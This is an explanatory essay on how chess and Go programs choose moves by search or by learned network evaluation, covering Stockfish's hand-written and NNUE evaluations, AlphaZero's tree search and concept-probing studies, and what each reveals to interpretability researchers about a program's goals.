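# Search and learned intuition: what each reveals about an agent's goals

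## What there is to read in a game-playing program

Programs that play chess, Go and similar board games choose their moves in two main ways. Some search, working out move by move what could follow from each option and comparing the results. Others rely on learned intuition, in which a trained neural network evaluates a position in a single pass, without trying out any moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which beat champion engines at chess, shogi and Go in 2017, combines the two.

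A search gives an outsider positions that any chess player can set up on a board, whereas a network gives a few numbers, and the only record of how it computed them is a very long list of multiplications and additions. AI safety researchers care about this difference because they want to know what a capable program is aiming for before anyone relies on it. Daniel Filan's *Challenge* (2021) sets an extremely demanding standard for understanding, which is to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Filan would have been surprised if that took less than ten person-years.

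### The tree and the score

A chess position's game tree has a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every reply, and so on until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) pointed out that because chess has no chance and no hidden information, every position is already won for White, won for Black or drawn. A program could find out which by searching the whole tree, but Shannon estimated that there are 10<sup>120</sup> variations, assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

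A program has to stop searching before the end of the game and score the positions where it stopped, using a rule called an evaluation function. A crude one for chess counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total. The program carries these scores back up the tree of moves, assuming the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. The resulting line of best play for both sides is called the principal variation, and it is the closest thing a search has to a stated plan.

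AlphaZero's network does a related job without a search tree. It takes in the board and returns a probability for each move, from its policy head, and an estimate of the game's result, from its value head (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The value head is also an evaluation function, but it is learned rather than written by hand.

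Early programmers were careful to distinguish counting pieces from the objective of the game. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program that learned to play checkers better than its author. The objective in checkers is to leave the opponent without a move. Samuel wrote that if the program could look far enough ahead, one would only need to ask whether the machine was still in the game. It could not, so he substituted a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the objective, such as "the piece ratio". If the sign of this proxy is reversed, the program plays give-away checkers, and learning can only make it better at giving pieces away. Samuel regarded the sign, which anyone with the code could read, as in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

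Samuel also described such measures as "intermediate goals", which blurs the difference between a proxy and a goal adopted during play. The programmer fixes a proxy in advance and the program applies it everywhere, whereas a goal adopted during play belongs to one position, such as taking a knight so that a pawn can get through. The two can conflict when keeping more pieces isn't the way to win. Suppose a player can force a win by giving up a rook. A program will give up the rook if its search reaches the win. With the same scoring rule but a search that stops one move short, it will keep the rook, and an onlooker might conclude that it cares about rooks for their own sake. Behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to what a program values, and there are formal limits on what anyone can infer about goals from it.

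### Two things that people call search

Machine-learning researchers also use the word "search" for training. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) breaks training into three steps: define a broad space of possible policies (rules for choosing what to do), set up a procedure for grading them, and search the space for one with a high grade. The candidates in this search are whole networks. Flint contrasts this with design, where the maker knows beforehand why the thing should work, as with chopsticks and microwave ovens.

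Flint was answering the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who uses the term "inaccessible information" for facts that a model may have learned in training but that nobody can check. People can check a model's prediction of what Alice will say, for example, but not its claim about what she is thinking. Without such a check, they cannot straightforwardly train the model to report what it has learned. Flint's example is a network that predicts the motions of the planets and so presumably contains something like the law of gravity, which no one can read off its weights. Rewarding the network for plausible explanations may produce ones that have little connection to the truth. One commenter doubted that the network would contain such a law, since ancient astronomers predicted the sky quite well without Newton. The same doubt applies to games, because strong play does not prove that a network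 contains the ideas a human would use to play as well.

The discussion below Flint's post shows how easily people confuse the two meanings of "search". A commenter, Vaniver, described AlphaZero as a mixture of search and design, with more high-level design than MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns how the game works instead of receiving the rules. Another commenter took the designed part to be the Monte Carlo tree search with which AlphaZero explores moves, and was puzzled. If having a designed part makes a program a hybrid, then OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, is also one, because people designed its training algorithm. And if you removed the tree search from AlphaZero, you would have to say that the design had gone and "only search remains". A reply agreed that OpenAI Five would be a hybrid, and added that as far as anyone knows, only biological evolution is search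 at every level. Flint, answering someone else, distinguished an outer level, where people use machine learning to search for a system that works, from an inner level, where the running system searches for explanations and plans.

Most of this dispute is about what "search" means. We can resolve that part by using "search" for exploring possible moves while choosing one, and "training" for the process of looking through possible networks. Under these definitions, AlphaZero searches whenever it plays, and its network is a product of training.

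In the comments on Filan's post, Richard Ngo argued that a trained model can contain a great deal of knowledge about Go even if the algorithm that produced it contains arbitrarily little, just as the laws of physics produced people but contain no knowledge themselves. The same distinction applies to goals. DeepMind's engineers gave the training process an exact definition of winning, but what the resulting network computes has to be investigated separately.

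### Kulveit's argument, and the replies

In 2022 Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI alignment, used AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, to argue against pressing people too hard for transparent reasoning. The argument is about human judgement, but it rests on an account of the program that goes roughly as follows.

AlphaGo has a tree search and a neural network. The tree is easy to read because the "argument" for a move is just a sequence of board positions. The network is mostly illegible because its output amounts to an intuition about how promising a position is, and that intuition depends on a huge number of past games in a way that is extremely hard to trace. AlphaGo could therefore show part of its reasoning, "but not the most important part".

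Kulveit says it would be easy to modify AlphaGo to offer explanations by finding a few lines of play that agree with the network's evaluation. The lines might well convince a viewer, who would still have only a superficial idea of why the program evaluated the position as it did. Kulveit thinks people do this constantly. They reach a conclusion through some well-trained black box in the head, then find a respectable argument for it. If an opponent demolishes the argument, they may keep the conclusion, since it never depended on the argument, or they may abandon a sound judgement because its justification was weak. A Go grandmaster who played only the moves that are easiest to justify would also become a much weaker player, as would AlphaGo if its engineers moved much of its computing effort from the network to the tree search. Kulveit recommends saying openly that a judgement comes from a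 black box, and reporting what experience trained it and how often it has been right.

The point about selected lines is the hardest to answer. A line that somebody chose because it agrees with the verdict can be a poor guide to what produced that verdict, even if every position in it is legal and every score is accurate. This is a small-scale case of Christiano's worry about plausible explanations.

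It is less clear whether the network matters more than the search, and ranking them does not mean much because the program depends heavily on both. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, with and without its search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the full program scored 5,185 and the network alone scored 3,055, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program. Yet its rating was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 with the help of a search. AlphaGo Zero's search could not run by itself either, because the network supplies the scores in its tree.

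AlphaZero chose its moves by tree search, as Silver and colleagues make clear, so a footnote to Kulveit's argument is wrong to describe its policy network as playing without it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes later chess networks that do play with almost no search, some of them in a single pass, at up to human master strength. *Chessformer* (2026) presents one of the strongest, a network of 191 million parameters derived from Leela Chess Zero, an open engine based on AlphaZero's design. The network was trained to match its move probabilities to the number of times a tree search had visited each move, so some of the search's calculation has passed into the network, where nobody can replay it.

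Kulveit gives no figures for the claim that shifting effort to the tree weakens play, but the match results in Silver and colleagues are at least consistent with it. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the engine Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games. However, these were different programs on different hardware, and AlphaZero itself played better when it had longer to search. Kulveit's claim is about search that displaces the network, and more search does no harm as long as the network still evaluates the positions.

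One commenter challenged the contrast. A tree search can be written out as a huge tree of board positions and a network as a huge list of arithmetic, and no human could read all of either. The reply in the thread was that size doesn't matter, because a tree can be split into sequences of positions that are each easy to read, and pruned until a person can manage it. The network's arithmetic can't be split that way. This seems right about the pieces, since a chess player can interpret a single position but not a single multiplication. But it skips over a difficulty with pruning. At its search speed, AlphaZero would examine nearly five million positions in a one-minute move, and a person might look at thirty. Something has to choose those thirty, so Kulveit's point about selected lines applies here too.

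A program can also be unpredictable even when its parts are readable. Donald Hobson, commenting on Filan's challenge, observed that you can easily write a brute-force search and still not know which moves it will make.

A network without a search tree still gives the reader a little to study. Another of Kulveit's commenters suggested letting the reader propose a different move and having the program play against itself from there. With enough patience, this shows that the reader's move loses, but it doesn't explain why, and the reader has to work out any general lesson.

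### Four questions

Something is legible if a person can read it off and check it against what the program does. A program may pass that test in one respect and fail it in another, so it helps to ask about four things separately:

1. What final outcome does the program pursue?
2. What does it value on the way?
3. What does it plan to do?
4. Why did it prefer this move to the others?

For Samuel's checkers program, all four questions have answers. It pursues a position in which the opponent cannot move. Along the way it values pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Its plan is the chain of moves that leads to the best score, and it prefers the first move in that chain because of that score. With two kings against one, nearly every path leads to a win, and an early version had no reason to prefer a short path to a long one. Samuel fixed this by subtracting a little from the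 score at each step back up the tree, which would make the program look to an onlooker as if it were in a hurry to finish.

Nobody wrote down such answers for a trained network, so people have to recover them, and board games are a good place to test whether they can. Shannon chose chess partly because its goal is sharply defined. Samuel also wanted a definite goal and fixed rules, as well as a game familiar to many people, so that they could understand the program's behaviour. The rules still define the goal for AlphaZero, whose training counted a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so claims about the network's goal can be checked against a known one.

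The check can distinguish between closely related goals. AlphaGo Zero was trained to maximise the probability of winning, and AlphaZero to maximise the expected result. These goals lead to the same moves in Go as AlphaGo Zero played it, without draws, but they can lead to different moves in chess, where draws are possible. If a player must choose between a certain draw and a gamble with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, maximising the probability of winning means gambling, while maximising the expected result means taking the draw. With a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the gamble is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

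Because the objective is known beforehand, an interpreter who concludes that a chess program is trying to win has discovered nothing, since that is true of any competent chess program. The other three questions are harder tests because their answers can't be inferred from the rules of the game.

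## Search with a hand-written evaluation, and what changed when a network replaced it

All four questions had answers for Samuel's checkers program because Samuel wrote its scoring rule. The same was once true of the chess engine Stockfish. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) recounts that Stockfish evaluated positions with a hand-written function from its first release in 2008 until 2020, when a small neural network became its main evaluation. The engine kept its search method, so comparing it before and after the change helps separate what a reader learned from the search from what the reader learned from the written rule.

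### How the search chooses a move

Stockfish uses minimax, the procedure in Shannon's small example, with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Minimax passes scores back up the tree, keeping the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on the program's turns.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision with less work. Suppose the program has found that move A is worth 40. It turns to move B, and the first reply it tries leaves it with 0. Since the opponent can choose that reply, B is worth at most 0, and the program drops it without trying the other replies. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee itself, here 40, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. With 30 moves available at every turn, a search six moves ahead, three by each side, ends in 729 million positions. If the program happens to try the best moves first, it needs to score only 53,999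 of them.

Pruning also leaves less of a record for a reader to study. The program gets an exact score for the move it plays, but often only an upper limit on the scores of the moves it rejects. It may reject move B after finding a single reply that makes B worse than move A. A chess player would accept that as a good reason, but it doesn't show how much worse B was.

### Tracing a choice to one number

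The old Stockfish scored the positions at the bottom of the tree with a weighted sum. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, writes it as

f(s) = w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + … + w<sub>N</sub>c<sub>N</sub>(s)

where s is the position, each c measures one chess concept and each w is the weight on that concept. Stockfish 8, the version that lost to AlphaZero, had these terms among others:

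- Material: the value of the pieces, by type and location.
- Imbalance: adjustments for particular combinations, such as a bonus for having both bishops.
- Mobility: how many safe squares the pieces can move to.
- King safety: weak squares near the king, the pawns sheltering it and the pieces that could attack it.
- Threats: attacks on the opponent's weak points.
- Passed pawns: the chance that pawns with no enemy pawn in their way will reach the far end and become queens.
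- Space: how many central squares are secure.

A toy version of such a rule has two terms and scores a position as 100 × pawns ahead + w × units of king safety. Suppose move A wins a pawn but exposes the king, move B changes little, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Move and reply | Pawns ahead | King safety | Score if w = 20 | Score if w = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | +1 | −3 | 40 | −20 |
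| A, second reply | +1 | −1 | 80 | 60 |
| B, first reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second reply | 0 | +1 | 20 | 40 |

The opponent picks the first reply in each case. With w = 20, A is worth 40 and B is worth 0, so the program plays A. With w = 40, A is worth −20 and B is still worth 0, so it plays B. The choice flips at w = 33⅓, where 100 − 3w = 0.

The weight sets how many units of king safety a pawn is worth. At w = 20 a pawn is worth five units, so giving up three units to win a pawn raises the evaluation. At w = 40 a pawn is worth only two and a half units, so the same trade lowers it. Anyone can use this to predict what the program will do at another weight, then run it and check.

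The real evaluation takes longer to trace. Pálsson lists every top-level weight as 1, so the numbers that matter are inside the terms. Stockfish also calculates each term once for the middlegame and once for the endgame, then blends the two according to the material left on the board. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) reports hundreds of intermediate features. A patient reader can still find every number and see how it affects a score. It may be harder to explain why a number has its particular value, because the developers tuned the terms by playing large numbers of test games, and sometimes the only justification for a weight may be that the engine won more often with it.

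### What the code does not show

The search tree is far too big for a person to read, even when the evaluation is readable. Pálsson estimates that Stockfish evaluates about 20 million positions per move, and the Stockfish team reports that version 18, released in 2026, can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. As Donald Hobson's comment about brute-force search suggested, someone can know the rule that generates such a tree without knowing which move the search will produce.

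A depth limit can also produce behaviour that looks like a motive. Suppose a program searches four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and is about to lose a bishop worth 300 that has no escape. If it makes a quiet move, the capture falls within the search and the score is −300. But the program can also push a pawn, creating a threat the opponent must answer by taking it, then do the same with a second pawn. After those four moves, the bishop is still on the board and the score is −200. The program chooses this line because −200 is the higher score, then loses the bishop as well, for a total of −500.

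Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. The program seems to be putting off bad news, but its evaluation has no term for delay. The apparent hurry of Samuel's program came from a subtraction visible in its code, whereas this apparent delay comes from where the search stops. A reader can confirm this in the last position of the principal variation, where the bishop is still under attack. If the search goes two moves deeper and there is no third pawn to offer, the program stops sacrificing pawns. Engines reduce the problem by continuing to search through captures before they score a position, but any search limit still leaves later moves unexamined.

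Some of a program's habits are harder to find in its code. In the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Dennett thought the remark was useful, because an opponent who believed it could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett concluded that the habit was, "in an entirely innocent way", an emergent property of the processes the engineers did build. Someone can therefore predict a program's play by attributing a goal to it, even if no line of code states that goal.

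Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes Dennett's passage and asks what inside the program could make the remark true. Robert Cummins, also a philosopher, sets aside as boring the possibility that the program writes itself an explicit goal of moving the queen while it runs. Several possibilities remain:

- The program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move is good enough. Its test for a good move rewards aggression, which suits the middlegame. Few opening moves pass the test, so the program reaches the queen too soon.
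- The program has poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Drawing the queen out is then really the opponent's goal.
- The program contains an instruction to bring out the queen early. Cummins argues that even this doesn't amount to a belief, because the program carries out the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The belief was the programmer's.

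Cummins counts a state as a belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and revise it in light of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that some philosophers think believing something requires an inner representation of it, while others think what matters is a disposition to act as if it were true. On the second view, the designer's remark could be literally correct.

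Whichever view is right, the mechanisms lead to different predictions. If the queen comes out because the program is rewarded for aggression, lowering the reward should keep it at home. If bad tactics in the centre are the cause, the queen may never come out against a weak opponent who fails to exploit them, so the remark about the queen might hold in nearly every game between strong programs and fail against a beginner. The old Stockfish terms could have produced a similar habit, since the mobility term rewards safe squares and a queen in the open usually has more of them than one boxed in behind its pawns. A reader would have to watch games as well as read code to discover such a habit. But watching games can mislead, as Garry Kasparov found in 1997 when he tried to make sense of the moves of IBM's Deep Blue, whose evaluation, according to *PAWN* (2026), was also human-designed.

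### A new evaluation inside the same search

The network that replaced Stockfish's hand-written terms is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu introduced the design in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a developer known as Nodchip brought it to Stockfish in 2019.

NNUE starts from facts about which piece stands on which square. A large first layer adds up numbers associated with those facts. A move changes only a few of the facts, so the program can adjust its previous total instead of starting again. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) explains that this allows the program to evaluate millions of positions during a search. This total then passes through one of eight small stacks of layers, depending on how many pieces are left on the board.

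On 6 August 2020 the developers added NNUE to the main version of Stockfish as an option. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two long matches between the network and hand-written evaluations. In 60,000 fast games the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points. In 40,000 slower games, with each engine running on eight processor threads, the lead was 89. The network version won both matches despite searching fewer positions. Chessprogramming wiki editors say it searched at about half the previous speed, although Pálsson calls the slowdown slight.

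These matches are the clearest evidence of what the network added, because both versions fed their scores into the same alpha-beta search. Later comparisons also include the effects of other improvements. Stockfish 12, released on 2 September 2020, used the network by default and typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 11 as it lost, but the Stockfish team had also retuned the rest of the engine. Other improvements also contributed to the rise that *PAWN* records, from an estimated 2,747 Elo for the original Stockfish to 3,692 for Stockfish 18.

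The hand-written evaluation remained in Stockfish beside the network for over three years, until the Stockfish team removed it in version 16.1, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) dates to 24 February 2024. Researchers still use its terms to describe chess positions and concepts. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* uses ten of them to describe the positions in which it gives human players advice, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used Stockfish 8's terms as a list of concepts to look for inside AlphaZero.

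If a network gives the four final positions in the toy example the same scores as before (40, 80, 0 and 20), the program still plays A, minimax still explains why, and the principal variation still ends in the position worth 40. But nobody can now split the 40 into a pawn gained and three units of king safety lost, and there is no w to change. A reader can alter the position, perhaps by putting a pawn back in front of the king, and see how the score changes. That shows what the pawn is worth in this position, but it may be worth a different amount in another.

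The search tree has the same form as before, but each score at the bottom now also includes a guess about how play would continue from there. The developers trained the first networks on evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth", so the networks were learning to predict what a search would find a few moves later.

Stockfish reports scores in centipawns, originally hundredths of a pawn's value. Since version 15.1, according to the Stockfish team's notes on version 16, a score of 100 centipawns has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, rather than an advantage worth one pawn.

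### Looking for the old terms in the network

While Stockfish contained both evaluations, researchers could score the same position with each. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) did this for 100,000 positions with Stockfish 14.1 in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. They tried to reconstruct the network's score as a weighted sum of the old terms, then estimated how much each term contributed to the fit. Their measure, the Shapley value, averages the improvement from adding a term to every possible combination of the others. The table gives the results for eight of the thirteen terms. "Winnable" lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win even with an advantage.

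| Term | Contribution to hand-written score | Contribution to network score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 |

For the hand-written score, the contributions of all thirteen terms add up to 1, as they should. For the network, Pálsson and Björnsson say that the old terms explain less than half of the variation, though the contributions they list add up to about three quarters. Either figure leaves at least a quarter of the variation unexplained. Some of that could come from familiar concepts combined in ways that a simple sum can't express, so it may not all be new chess knowledge.

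The network's evaluation is otherwise familiar. Material contributes most, and the network's piece values are close to those in chess books. King safety is the exception, contributing less than a quarter of what it did in the hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. They found that the hand-written rule often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and that the network was more realistic. They infer that the network has learned a better way to assess king safety, which doesn't correspond to the old formula, and they don't think king safety matters less in the stronger engine.

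Similarly, the old threats term contributes almost nothing to the network's score, yet in the positions inspected, the network was better at judging forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The hand-written version would have needed to search ahead to find some of these. The network may do better partly because it was trained on the results of searches. A low number in the table means that the network makes little use of Stockfish's old formula for a concept, but the network may still have the concept in another form.

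Pálsson and Björnsson also examined the network with probes, small models trained to predict a concept from a network's internal activity. Every concept was easier to predict from the first layer's output than from the raw input. Accuracy was more than four times higher for "winnable" but hardly rose for space. King safety and threats were hard to predict from either.

A successful probe shows that a network contains information about a concept, but not how the network uses it. For example, a probe might recover the number of pawns on dark squares from a network whose evaluation ignores that number. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing its goals and its model of the world, as well as finding its concepts.

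Researchers can test whether a concept matters in chess by training a network without it and measuring how much worse it plays. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), did this with Stockfish 15.1 and six concepts. For each concept, they deleted every training position in which it was present, trained a new network on the rest, and had it play 9,000 games against an engine trained on everything. A network trained without positions where only one side has a queen was 31.6 Elo points weaker. The drop was 21.7 points for the advantage of having both bishops, 11.7 for both rooks, 10.0 for both knights, and 6.7 for endings where each side has one bishop, on opposite colours. As a check, they included a concept that should be useless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. Removing it lowered the rating by 1.8 points, which was within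 the margin of error.

They then compared these losses with how accurately probes could recover each concept from the normal network. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.73, depending on the type of probe, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They call this moderate, but it is weak evidence because with only six concepts, a correlation of that size could quite easily arise by chance. The individual cases are more informative. Probes recovered the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, but losing the bishop pair did about twice as much damage.

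Low probe accuracy can also mislead. In a separate experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. As training went on, a linear probe got worse at detecting from those numbers whether White had a queen, even though the reconstructed board showed that the information was still there. A probe that was itself a small neural network did much better. This weakens the 2023 results for king safety, which came from linear probes. The table above doesn't depend on probes, and it still shows that the old formula explains little of the network's score.

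A better guide to a concept's importance was how much a probe's accuracy dropped when the network was trained without that concept. This drop correlated with the loss in playing strength, with coefficients between 0.83 and 0.92. The method requires training a new network for every concept. Pálsson and Björnsson could train theirs on a single desktop graphics card, but they acknowledge that other models may need too much computing power for the method to be practical.

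Stockfish's developers have put some chess concepts back by hand, as inputs to the network. In version 18, the inputs include which pieces are under threat. According to the Stockfish team, version 19, also from 2026, drops some of those inputs as redundant and adds others that describe pairs of pawns. Anyone reading the code can therefore see that the network receives information about threats, but training still determines how much a threat is worth.

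## How AlphaZero chooses a move and how much its search tree explains

Stockfish's network only scores positions, and hand-written rules still determine which lines the engine searches. AlphaZero's tree search uses its network's move probabilities, p, to select which lines to search and the network's predicted result, v, to score the positions it reaches.

The name Monte Carlo tree search comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing quick simulated games from it to the end. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui still did this alongside its networks. Silver and colleagues dropped the simulated games from AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero doesn't use them either, so most of the lines in its tree stop mid-game.

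### One visit at a time

For every move in the tree, the search stores the network's probability for it (the prior, P), the number of times it has visited the move (N) and the average value of the positions it has visited beyond that move (Q). Each round of the search has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program keeps following the move with the highest total of Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N), until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The total visits are those to all the moves available at that point, and c is a constant.
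2. The network evaluates the new position once, which gives a value for the position and a prior for each move from it.
3. The program passes the value back up the line, adds one visit to each move along the way and updates the averages. The value changes sign at every turn, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Everything after Q in the formula is a bonus for exploring. It is large for moves the network likes, and it shrinks each time the search visits the move. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, write the formula this way and set c to 2 for small board games. With c = 1.5, a search that has made 15 visits might look like this:

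| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | 0.70 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Bishop move | 0.20 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Pawn push | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The search next examines the pawn push, which the network's intuition rated lowest. If the new position is worth −0.30, the average for the pawn push drops to 0.05 and its total to 0.25, and the search then examines the bishop move.

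When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because a high average might rest on only one or two positions. A move gets many visits only if its average stays high as the search examines more positions or if it started with a high prior. Here, a search that stopped after 15 visits would play the knight move because of the network's prior, even though that move has the lowest average of the three. If the priors were equal and the averages unchanged, the visits would split about 3, 4 and 8, and the program would push the pawn.

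The averages matter more as the search runs longer. If they stayed at the values in the table, the pawn push would catch up with the knight move after about 50 total visits, and it would have about 650 visits out of 800.

A very low prior can keep a move out of the search. Suppose a fourth move has a prior of 0.001. In the version that Grupen and colleagues describe, an unvisited move starts with a Q of 0, so its total is 0.0015 × √(total visits). As long as some other move has an average of at least 0.10, the search will make more than 4,400 visits before trying the fourth move once. So if a move is missing from the tree, we can't conclude that the program found something wrong with it. During training, AlphaZero's engineers added random noise to the priors at the top of the tree, which gave neglected moves a better chance of being searched.

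### How the network learns from the search

AlphaZero trains on games against itself, with 800 rounds of search for each move. Every position from these games supplies two targets for the network: the share of visits that the search gave each move, written π, and the final result of the game, z. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π<sub>a</sub> log p<sub>a</sub> + λ‖θ‖²

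The squared term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The sum over moves a penalises low probabilities for moves that the search visited often. The term with λ discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from fitting its training games too closely.

In the example above, 800 visits would give shares of about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.81, while the priors were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The policy part of the loss is about 2.0 and would fall to about 0.6 if the priors matched the shares exactly. If the network had predicted a result of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the value part would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

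The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how this becomes a cycle in AlphaGo Zero. The network starts with random weights, and each round of training uses games that the previous network played with the help of the search. The search usually picks much better moves than the network would by itself, so the network improves by imitating it, which in turn makes the search stronger. To get more varied games, McGrath and colleagues had their AlphaZero pick its first 30 half-moves partly at random, favoring moves the search had visited more. After that, it always played the most visited move.

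This training gives both outputs a fairly exact meaning, although the network gives no reasons for either. A prior of 0.70 is a forecast that a search would spend about 70% of its visits on that move, and v is a forecast of how the game would end if AlphaZero played both sides.

### What can be read from the tree

After a search, anyone with access to the program can read each move's prior, visit count and average value, and can follow the most visited move at each step to get the principal variation. In one respect, this is more than Stockfish provides, because alpha-beta pruning often leaves only an upper limit on a rejected move's score, whereas AlphaZero has an estimate for every move it visited and a count of the positions behind that estimate. A large difference between a move's prior and its share of visits also shows that the search changed the network's initial assessment.

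*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows this happening in a game against Stockfish. A diagram summarises a single search at intervals between 100 and a million rounds, each time showing the ten most visited positions with their values and visit counts. AlphaZero considers pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually pushes one to d5. The change is easy to follow, though by the end the diagram shows only ten positions out of as many as a million. The diagram selects lines by visit count, which is safer than selecting them because they agree with the verdict, the practice Kulveit warned about.

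The lines can be long and readable. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which most players would capture a pawn with the rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1. The main line runs for 15 half-moves and ends with the assessment "White is better". A chess player can check each move but will not find out why White is better at the end, because that evaluation comes from the network's value head. Schut and colleagues explain that White is regrouping its pieces on the queenside. This interpretation is helpful, but it is their own, since the tree contains only moves and numbers.

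The search tree explains each line only up to its last position, unless the game is over at that point. If a line ends in checkmate, the rules determine the score, and a reader can check it completely.

Even with the final values available, AlphaZero's scores are harder to trace than Stockfish's. Stockfish's score for a move comes from one position at the end of the principal variation, while AlphaZero's is the average value of all the positions it visited after the move. Suppose the search has visited ten positions after a rook sacrifice. Nine follow poor defences and have a value of 0.6 each, and one follows the correct defence and has a value of −0.8. Minimax would score the sacrifice at −0.8, but the average is 0.46. As the search continues, more visits will go to the correct defence and the average will fall, but it may never match the value of any one position.

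Averaging makes AlphaZero's scores harder to trace but also more dependable. Silver and colleagues point out that a network's evaluations contain errors, which tend to cancel out when averaged over many positions, whereas minimax passes the biggest errors up to the top of the tree.

The opponent's replies in a principal variation are the moves AlphaZero would choose in the opponent's place, though they are easy to misread as predictions about the actual opponent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a program of this kind models the opponent with its own policy, with the roles reversed. If a weaker player falls for a trick, that doesn't show AlphaZero set a trap, because its search assumed an opponent as good as itself.

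### Explaining a search to a chess player

A few programs try to explain a search in words. DecodeChess is probably the best known, according to McGrath and colleagues. It explains a position using familiar chess concepts, working from an extensive search tree produced by a chess engine, and treats a concept as relevant only if it provably affects the course of the game. Under that rule, a pin would count only if the pinned piece's inability to move changed what happened in the tree.

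This is better than choosing an explanation because it sounds right, since the tree can show that an explanation is wrong. But the explanation still depends on which lines the engine searched and on the scores at the end of them. McGrath and colleagues thought something similar would be worth trying on AlphaZero's search, but left search out of their own study to concentrate on the intuitive side of AlphaZero's play.

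Another approach learns from internet forum discussions of chess games to generate commentary on each move. The commentary may reflect how players talk about a move without having any connection to an engine's reasons for choosing it.

McGrath and colleagues also mention an experiment with saliency maps, which highlight the pieces that matter most to a program's chosen move. Players rated between 1600 and 2000 solved tactical puzzles using maps made by different methods, and their accuracy and solving time differed significantly depending on the method. The right highlighting can therefore help people solve puzzles, but it falls far short of explaining a search, since a map can highlight a knight without showing that the knight matters because of a fork three moves later.

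A more direct way to test an explanation would be to have people predict the program's behaviour. They could study the tree for one position, then say what the program would play if a certain pawn were missing. If the explanation conveyed the program's actual reasons, their predictions should be more accurate than those of people who saw only the chosen move.

### How strength divides between the network and the search

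If most of AlphaZero's strength came from the search, the unexplained network might not matter much. In *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search*, a LessWrong user asked how well the trained program would play without the search, wanting a data point for discussions about how powerful an AI can be with and without it. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's rating was already known to be 2,130 Elo points lower without the search.

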